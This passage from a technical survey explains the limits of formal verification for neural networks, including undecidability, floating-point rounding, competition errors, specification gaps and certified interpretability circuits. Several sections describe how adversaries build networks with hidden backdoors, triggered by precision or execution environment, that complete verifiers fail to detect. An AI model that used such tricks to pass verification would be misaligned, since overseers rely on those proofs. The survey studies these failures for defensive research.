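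Transformers can also be impossible to verify, even when they read their input only once. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer encoder (a transformer that reads a whole sequence and returns a verdict), whether some input makes it answer "yes". The proof assumes the idealised form of encoder that researchers usually use to study what transformers can compute. The problem can arise even without a loop in the network, because an input could contain a complete record of a program's run. Attention can compare distant parts of the record, so an encoder might be able to check that each step follows from the last. It would then answer "yes" to some input exactly when the program stops.

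Two assumptions can change this answer:

- **Length.** If inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many sequences of tokens, and a program can try them all.
- **Precision.** With fixed-width arithmetic, Sälzer and colleagues find that the problem becomes decidable because attention is more limited. For instance, if an encoder spreads its attention evenly over a long enough sequence, each position's share will eventually round to zero.

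They prove that some versions of the problem are NEXPTIME-hard even with fixed-width arithmetic. NEXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time. Unlike NP-completeness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P ≠ NP, because some problems in NEXPTIME are proven to have no such algorithm.

An incomplete verifier can still prove particular claims about inputs of any length. Xie and Alanwar's method does so for some small models that process text with a fixed-size memory.

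### Rice's theorem and its scope

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not make all verification impossible, although it can sound that way.

The proof uses Turing's result. Given a program P, we write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, does something that gives the new program the property. We could then use any algorithm that detects the property to determine whether P stops.

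A feedforward network can't "first run P", because it always finishes after a fixed number of steps and P may need any number. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to these networks, and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks with linear specifications. The theorem is about methods that have to work for every program, so it doesn't make any single question about a single program undecidable. Such a question has a fixed answer, and a program that prints this answer exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

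A system that finishes on every input can still be impossible to verify in general. The transformer encoders are an example, and their inputs can be of any length. By contrast, a network that classifies 784-pixel images with 256 brightness levels has a finite number of possible inputs, about 10^1888, so a program could in principle run the network on all of them, whatever its activation function.

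Isac and colleagues mention work on a ReLU network that acts as an agent, repeatedly interacting with an environment, with its actions affecting its later inputs. No algorithm can verify every system of this kind against properties written in a logic that can describe many possible futures, even though each step only requires running a feedforward network.

Rice's theorem can apply directly to a language model with tools. Suppose the model can run code, read and write files of unlimited size, and continue indefinitely. Suppose also that it follows instructions reliably, and that its starting instructions are to run program P and send an email when P finishes. It will then send an email only if P finishes, and always if it does. A verifier that could always predict from the starting instructions whether the model will ever send an email would therefore solve the halting problem. Only the instructions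 change with P, while the model's weights stay the same.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because their memory is finite, but even one gigabyte has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, too many to check one by one. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem more like verifying a very deep network, provided that the verifier also has an exact description of every tool. Restricting what the system can do can be much easier than verifying its behaviour. If every email has to pass through a small program that rejects all emails, a developer can prove that none get out by checking that program and confirming that emails can't bypass it, without analysing the network.

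## What a verified answer does not cover

A verifier usually treats a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs the network with numbers of limited precision. In real arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 - 10^16 is 1. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart and the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16. If it calculates 10^16 - 10^16 + 1 instead, it gets 1.

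Rounding can therefore make a correct proof false for the running program. Suppose a programmer adds 1 to the output of g and then subtracts the sum above:

g(x1, x2) + 1 - (10^16 + 1 - 10^16)

Over the real numbers this still equals g, so it never exceeds 2.75 on the square, and a verifier would be right to return "holds". But a program that evaluates the bracket from left to right returns g + 1, which is 3 at (1, 0).

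### Attacks that exploit rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding can defeat a complete verifier. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, on two small image classifiers. For each classifier, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels could alter the classification. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched for a permitted change that altered the running network's answer.

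They repeated this for five common ways of computing the same network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. For small photographs, they succeeded on 25 of the 32 images with a fast method called Winograd convolution, but on only 6 with another method on the same GPU. Whether a proof holds in practice can therefore depend on a choice of software that is not part of the proof.

These images were deliberately close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary images are at risk. Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness to slightly larger changes than necessary as a fix, because it provides no guarantee and because someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger. Loose bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia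 and Rinard also designed networks that fooled CROWN.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) also considered malicious designers. They built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier calculated. They could also add a backdoor (hidden behaviour that its designer can trigger) to any network without the verifier detecting it. Perturbing the weights very slightly stops this attack, but they conjecture that others are possible.

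Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the real-number network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce where it runs, including those that result from random variation in the order of additions. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

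They also built backdoors that respond to the computing environment instead of the input. Their digit classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in some environments and 0.11% in others. With one backdoor, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when a GPU processed images one at a time instead of in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier set-ups on 100 images each. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision, which is active in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit, or the reverse. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of additions, all ten set-ups found the easiest and missed the hardest. Four found the third, which the researchers attributed to luck. The hardest one never activated in the eight environments they tried, so missing it had no practical effect there. The precision backdoor is more worrying because both formats are common.

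Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because it only gives more accurate answers about the real-number network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a robustness verifier that uses exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct. The verifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input moves. For g this constant is 2, so moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most 2d. Since g is 2 at (1, 0), a classifier that answers "yes" when g exceeds 1 must also answer "yes" at every point less than 0.5 away.

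Murray searched for counterexamples to this verifier's proofs on three normally trained image classifiers and found none for test images at the usual distances. Counterexamples did exist at distances of about a millionth or less. Murray then changed the weights of the digit classifier to enlarge its rounding errors, which lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a similarly altered classifier of small photographs, the search found counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

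The risk therefore depends heavily on who supplied the weights. If a company trained its own network in the ordinary way, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a robustness proof like these, although the proof doesn't rule this out. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger can't assume the risk is low.

### Wrong answers in competitions

Rounding also makes it hard to judge verifiers. Until 2026, the yearly competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints, as long as the violation was within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1.0001, 0) would count as a counterexample to the true claim that g never exceeds 2 on the square. One verifier could then prove the claim while another submitted this point to refute it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

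Under the new rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the verifier still gets full points, but the organisers can't use its answer to penalise verifiers that returned "holds". The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the choice of software.

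In the regular track, the organisers counted the following errors:

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The first column combines two kinds of failure. A false "holds" is dangerous, whereas a "violated" without a valid counterexample is mostly a nuisance, because a user can notice that the counterexample is missing or doesn't work. Agate, an unfinished program by one developer, settled 254 questions, all by proof. It never supplied a valid counterexample, and missing ones may account for much of its total in that column.

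The other five verifiers, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no recorded errors. Some errors may have gone undetected, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept "holds" unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample.

*SoundnessBench*, the set of problems with hidden counterexamples, provides a more direct test. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built it by training 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. This gave them 206 questions for which "holds" is certainly wrong. They mixed in ordinary questions so that developers could not assume that every question had a counterexample, but the 2025 competition's version omitted these.

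Three well-known verifiers returned false proofs. For two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a shared software library. The error affected average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and average the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong when it moved by a different distance. The developers have since fixed this. Before the fix, both verifiers could return the same wrong answer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

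The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which returned "holds" for at least 90% of the vision-transformer questions that had hidden counterexamples. It also reported proofs that year for an entire competition benchmark of vision transformers, but the organisers later found those results unsound. Its developers suspect a problem in how it used an outside solver, but nobody has established the cause. This is a reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs out of 200 on the vision-transformer benchmark in 2026.

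Competition settings can also hide errors. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on nine questions from the SAT ReLU benchmark, on which it had made no mistakes in 2025. They turned off its preliminary search for counterexamples but kept its other default settings. On an ordinary processor, it returned "holds" for two questions that had counterexamples. Users who rely on the default settings may get less reliable answers than the competition results suggest.

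### What the numerical remedies cost

Directed rounding protects a verifier's own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the opening example, it would place 10^16 + 1 between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. That range contains both answers a computer might give.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds of this kind also cover the running program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. These details are often unavailable to the verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive networks, doesn't record the order of operations. Software may use different algorithms on different hardware, and parallel execution can change the order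 from one run to the next.

Directed rounding is also slow. In Tsao and Talbot's tests, the version of PyRAT that rounds this way settled only one of the nine questions in five minutes. PyRAT's GPU version relies on a library that can't control rounding, and it gave two wrong answers. Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, JET, rounds safely on a GPU and made no mistakes, but it settled only two of the questions.

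Murray takes a different approach, which is to bound how far the running network's output can drift from the real-number output, and demand that much extra margin before certifying an image. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified:

| Classifier | Ignoring rounding | With an allowance for rounding | With an allowance based partly on measurements |
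|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

These results are for 32-bit arithmetic, and the measurements come from running the network at higher precision. The allowance made no difference in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could not certify any images. This is a serious limit because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats for speed. The method also assumes standard rounding, which some hardware doesn't use.

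Another option is to verify the program's code instead of the real-number network, because the two can behave differently. For example, x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than a single layer.

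Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Quantized networks use whole numbers, often of only 8 bits. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the format. Jia and Rinard note that verification can be both sound and complete for binarized networks, the extreme case in which weights and activations take only two values. But coarse rounding can reduce a network's accuracy, and most verifiers are designed for real numbers. No verifier could prove anything about the competition's traffic-sign networks, which are partly binarized.

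### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs like the one in average pooling need a different remedy. A verifier is a large program that developers keep changing to make it faster, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature one correct as close to infeasible. Instead, a verifier can write a proof of each "holds" answer for a much simpler program to check.

The proof about g shows what such a file might contain. When the sum unit is off, the triangle relaxation gives g ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of -x2 ≤ 1 gives g ≤ 2. For this case, the file only has to list the constraints and the multipliers. The checker multiplies and adds, does the same for the other two cases, and confirms that the three cases cover the whole square. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or decided where to split.

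A proof checker must itself be reliable. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou and used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it was exposed to some of the same errors as the verifier. Researchers then wrote a checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, this led to the first certified proof checker for neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic made checking slower.

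The proofs can also be extremely large, because they cover every case in the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so that people can use a checker built by a different team. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

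Few verifiers can do this so far. The competition's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring proofs for "holds" answers, which would make it much easier to detect false proofs from individual verifiers. Still, a checked proof normally applies to the network as computed with real numbers. A proof checker with perfect arithmetic would accept the proof for the altered version of g at the start of this section, but the running program would still return 3.

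### From vectors to the world

Even a proof about the running program only covers the property that someone wrote down. Local robustness is popular partly because it is easy to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues express it as follows, for a given input x̂ and small constants ε and δ:

if ‖x̂ - x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) - f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for every x.

In words, a small change to this input causes only a small change in the output.

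Nobody has an accepted formula of this kind for "recognises pedestrians". It would have to describe which of all possible images show a pedestrian, and people train networks on examples because they can't write that description. The usual substitute is to require robustness around each image in a dataset. Suppose a verifier proves that a digit classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Moving a sharp white digit one pixel to the left changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so the proof doesn't cover the moved image, even though anyone would read it as the same digit.

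The classifier may also be wrong about the original image. Local robustness then guarantees only that the classifier makes the same mistake on similar images. A developer can require the correct label instead, but a person has to supply that label, and the proof still covers only images near the original.

For "is honest", even the choice of variables in the formula is unclear. A false statement can be an honest mistake, so the specification would need one variable for what the model represents as true and another for what it outputs. Finding the first variable inside a network is difficult because it requires matching the network's internal values to human concepts. A developer could use a second network to detect pedestrians or dishonesty and write the specification in terms of its output. The proof would then show only that the first network agrees with the second, including where the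 second is wrong.

Specifications about the world also need a link to the vectors that a network receives. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for a program that contains a network into three parts:

1. The network has a stated property, expressed in vectors.
2. Once we include the code that turns real objects into vectors and outputs back into decisions, this gives a property in the terms of the original problem.
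3. That property ensures that the whole program does what its users want.

Most neural-network verifiers check only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, not how those numbers relate to the original problem. This *embedding gap* can cause trouble even for simple data. A program might represent "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, while the verifier allows every number in between. The verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which means nothing in the original problem. It can avoid this by checking "yes" and "no" separately, but 20 such inputs would have about a million combinations.

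The same thing can happen with g. Suppose each input is a yes-or-no answer, with -1 for "no" and 1 for "yes". On the four meaningful combinations, g returns only 0 or 2. A verifier that checks the whole square would reject this true claim and return (0.5, 0), where g is 1, as a counterexample.

One property required of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks is that they must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The formal version of this property is defined over five input numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can satisfy the property and still give dangerous advice.

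Better specification languages can reduce mistakes, but they don't define concepts such as "pedestrian". In VNN-LIB, the competition's original format, the one-line robustness formula could take a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier, and users had to rewrite "for every input" by hand as a search for counterexamples. The format also couldn't express comparisons between two networks. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. CAISAR and Vehicle, two higher-level languages, let users write shorter specifications, and Vehicle can also describe the translation between a program's data and the network's vectors.

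### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend verification to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

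A proof that a system is safe according to the world model covers only the conditions that model includes. Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 20 metres. The distance it needs is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ measures the grip of the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 54 km/h on a dry road with μ = 0.7, it needs about 16 metres, so a proof would succeed. On ice with μ = 0.1, it needs about 115 metres. If the world model omits ice, the proof can be free of mistakes and the car can still fail to stop in time.

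In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that this problem is severe for the most important dangers. Proofs establish facts about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the model behind them matches it. Dickson gives the example of machines that make DNA. Proving that such a machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting how any DNA sequence could affect a human body, and biology has no model that can do this. Even a perfect model would need measurements of its starting conditions that are more detailed than anyone can take.

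One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The car's model could allow any μ from 0.1 to 0.8, so the proof would cover ice. But to stop within 20 metres in the worst case, the car could never drive faster than about 23 km/h. The car could also measure the road's grip and slow down only when necessary, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor. This reply works for uncertainties that someone has thought of and can put limits on, but it helps much less with possibilities missing from the model.

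Another reply is to choose a narrower specification. A DNA machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. Proving this requires a model of the machine but not of human biology. The earlier email filter example relies on the same idea. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine could make fewer useful things. Narrow specifications like this seem the most promising use of the proposal, because they replace a prediction about the whole world with a restriction on one device. They offer less for a general-purpose assistant, whose advice can cause harm through what people do with it.

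Dickson also doubted that AI would make this kind of verification much easier in time to help. Recent progress on the mathematical part counts against that view. Murray used AI tools to help develop a theory of rounding errors and to write its proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step, and Vibecheck's developers also relied on such a tool. These advances make proofs easier to produce, but they don't show that AI can build an accurate model of a human body or a society. Murray still had to audit the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements by hand, because Rocq can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem is the one its author meant.

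## Checking an explanation as a verification problem

Most of the claims so far have been about a network's outputs, such as whether g ever exceeds 2.75. A verifier can also check an explanation, because the statement that an explanation is right for every input is itself a claim about outputs. Consider the network

m(x1, x2) = max(0, g(x1, x2) - 2.75),

which is g with one more ReLU at the end. Suppose someone explains m by saying that it always outputs 0. Explanations don't get much simpler, and on the square this one is true exactly when g never exceeds 2.75. Anyone who can check the explanation can therefore settle the claim about g, and they will meet the same difficulties. Interval arithmetic only shows that g is at most 4, which leaves m anywhere between 0 and 1.25.

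The same construction works for any ReLU network and any threshold. Deciding whether a network's output stays at or below a threshold everywhere on a box is coNP-complete, so checking the explanation "it always outputs 0" is at least as hard, even though the explanation is easy to understand.

If the explanation is itself a ReLU network, checking it is also no harder than verification. We can subtract the explanation from the network and use a verifier to check whether the difference stays between -δ and δ, for some tolerance δ. For the explanation of g as 2·max(0, x1), a verifier could return the input (0, 1), where the difference is 1.

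Random testing is a weak substitute. If we replace 2.75 with 1.99 in the definition of m, the explanation becomes false, but only on about 0.25% of the square. A test at 100 random points would miss the error 78% of the time.

Verification is still hard in the worst case when an explanation covers only a small region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard on any set of inputs with some width in every direction, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

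Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but the work can still grow quickly with network size. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has at most roughly n^(hd) linear pieces, and a program can check them one by one. For five inputs and six layers of 50 units, that limit is about 10^51. An algorithm would scale much better if its running time were a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that no such algorithm exists for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, unless a standard assumption about parameterized complexity classes is false.

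### Comparing a circuit with its network

A circuit is an explanation that attributes a behaviour to some of a network's parts. To test one, researchers keep those parts, replace the values of all the others (patching), and check whether the output stays close to the original. They usually do this on a finite set of examples. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan use a verifier to test whole regions instead.

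Their first guarantee is *input robustness*. The researcher chooses a region Z, a tolerance δ and fixed values for the parts outside the circuit, and requires that

|circuit(z) - network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Suppose the circuit in g is the sum unit alone, with the difference unit set to 0. At (0, 0.5) the difference unit is off anyway, so the circuit matches g exactly and a test there alone would show no error. But if each input can vary by up to 0.3 from that point, the difference unit can reach 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.1 but not for any smaller tolerance.

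The second guarantee, *patching robustness*, concerns the values of the parts outside the circuit. Researchers often set these parts to zero, which critics call arbitrary because a part may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues instead hold the circuit's own input x fixed and let the other parts take every combination of values that they take when the full network runs on some input in Z. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's output on x for every such combination.

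One guarantee can hold where the other fails. At (1, 0), g's difference unit is 1. Setting it to 0 halves the output from 2 to 1, so the sum unit alone fails badly under zeroing. If we instead replace the difference unit's value only with those it takes on points of the square within 0.1 of (1, 0) in each input, which range from 0.8 to 1.1, the output stays between 1.8 and 2.1. The sum unit alone is therefore patching-robust there with δ = 0.2.

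Standard verifiers answer questions about one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into a single larger one, which they call a siamese encoding:

1. Make a copy of the circuit and place it beside the full network.
2. For input robustness, feed the same input to both and fix the missing parts of the copy at their chosen values.
3. For patching robustness, feed x to the copy and z to the full network, and wire the full network's values into the copy wherever a part is missing.
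4. Ask the verifier whether the circuit's output can differ from the network's by more than δ.

To check both guarantees at once, they use three copies, with the third supplying the patched values.

This comparison can be harder for a verifier than a question about either network alone, because the verifier must account for the shared parts cancelling. In the example around (0, 0.5), the true difference between g and the circuit never exceeds 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of the sum unit as unrelated, so it can only show that the difference lies between -1.1 and 1.2.

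### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full network always agrees with itself, so a certificate of agreement is only informative if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a network with two yes-or-no inputs and six parts:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six parts. The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, which leaves x2. Here a circuit counts as faithful if it returns x2 for all four possible inputs when the missing parts are set to 0.

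| Kind | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts | v6 is unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | v2 and v3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 | v1 alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 | Nothing |

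The last two correspond to the "minimal" and "minimum" reasons that *FAME* distinguishes for input features. The first example in the table differs from the one in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which presents the circuit v1 to v5 as only quasi-minimal. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts changes the output for some input.

These differences matter because a paper may call a circuit minimal without saying in which sense. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, examined the criteria, including minimality, from a well-known study of a language-model circuit. They found that a circuit can meet all these criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also does.

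### When a greedy search is enough

The simplest way to find a small circuit is to start with the full network and consider each part once, removing it if the verifier certifies that the rest is still faithful. Repeating this until no more parts can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. In the XOR network, the search removes v6 and then stops with five parts left, regardless of the order in which it considers them, even though v1 alone would be a faithful circuit.

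As with sufficient reasons, this can't happen if faithfulness is *monotone*, meaning here that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, the search would have removed the extra parts when it tested them, so a single pass always reaches a subset-minimal circuit.

The XOR network breaks monotonicity because v1 is faithful but v1 with v2 is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone if it requires both kinds of robustness at once and two further conditions hold. The region that supplies the patched values must contain the input region, and the network's internal values must be "closed under concatenation". This means that if we take some parts' values from one input and other parts' values from another, some input in the region must produce that combination. A part added to the circuit then computes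 a value that the patching already allowed, so adding it creates no new outputs.

Closure is a very strong condition. In g, the sum unit reaches 2 at (1, 1) and the difference unit reaches 2 at (1, -1), but no point in the square gives both. The problem is more basic in deeper networks, where the first layer's values determine the second layer's. We therefore can't combine first-layer values from one input with second-layer values from another unless the second layer is constant over the region. Read literally, the condition fails for almost any deep network someone would want to apply it to. We could instead let each outside part vary independently over its whole interval-arithmetic range. Faithfulness would then be monotone, but circuits would face a harsher test and would probably be larger.

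For cardinal minimality, they look for *blocking sets*, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. Suppose removing A breaks it, and so does removing B and C together. If faithfulness is monotone, every faithful circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set is a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. If the verifier certifies that set as faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller. Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, each of v1 to v5 is a blocking set, so the bound is five parts, but the smallest faithful circuit has one.

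### Sampled and certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested their method with α,β-CROWN on four small vision networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), one small photographs (CIFAR-10) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, uses pictures of the runway to estimate a quantity used to steer a taxiing aircraft. They treated each neuron as a part in the MNIST network and each filter, which looks for one pattern across an image, as a part in the other three.

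For each circuit, the researchers ran the greedy search twice using three images. One search accepted a removal if the output stayed within the tolerance on those images. The other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within the tolerance on every image within a small distance of them.

| Network | Parts | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified circuit: size | Certified: time |
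|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

(The MNIST network's layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although the paper sometimes gives the total as 31.)

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but on CIFAR-10 each took about 50 minutes to find, roughly 13,000 times as long as a sampled one. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out.

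The sampled search used no altered images, so its low scores are not surprising. They show that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on the images around them. A method that also searched for bad cases near each image might have done much better with less computation than a verifier needs, though it could not have proved that no bad cases remained.

The results also depend on how one measures agreement. For the classifiers in the table, only the score for the correct class must stay close to the network's, within 2 (5 for traffic signs). The other scores are unrestricted, so a certified circuit may still choose a different class from the network. In another MNIST test, the correct class had to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits were then robust 73% of the time, and certified circuits had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.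 When every score had to stay within 4 of the original, certified circuits needed 28 of the 34 neurons.

For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with those found by setting the missing parts to zero or to their average values. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of the uncertified circuits were robust. On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20, probably because setting neurons to zero disrupts the network more than setting them to values they take on similar images. On CIFAR-10 the certified circuits took 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

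They then required both kinds of robustness on 50 MNIST digits and looked for blocking sets of up to three parts, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound allowed, and would be the smallest possible if faithfulness were monotone.

The regions in these experiments were small. Each MNIST pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to 29. A researcher can therefore get a small circuit that holds for a few nearly identical images, or a circuit that covers more images but includes most of the network.

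### A circuit in a modified GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, certified a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2, but first had to change the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, used simpler functions elsewhere, and replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which earlier tokens to read. The final circuit has only three connections and passes through one layer of neurons and one of the programmed heads.

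The verifier took 67 seconds to prove four properties of this circuit on 1,280 listed prompts. The circuit always chooses the right mark, ignores irrelevant content, and needs each of its three connections for some prompts. Its choice also stays the same if each number in the vector from which the model computes its output changes by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on every listed prompt would have been enough to check its choices, but not the last property, which covers infinitely many vectors. The proofs do not extend to other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

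Before building this circuit, Somani tried to find exact circuits in the unmodified model. One circuit for a similar task, closing brackets, was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

The certificate also doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. When Somani disabled both programmed heads, the full model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it must have another way to choose the mark. The original heads were just as dispensable before Somani replaced them.

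### A different kind of certified circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use "certified" for something else. Their certificate concerns how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, run a standard search on what is left, and repeat this many times. A part is certified as in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if it leaves it out that often. Otherwise the method gives no verdict on the part. With high statistical confidence, these decisions then stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

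r = log(1.5 - τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the probability of deleting each example. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

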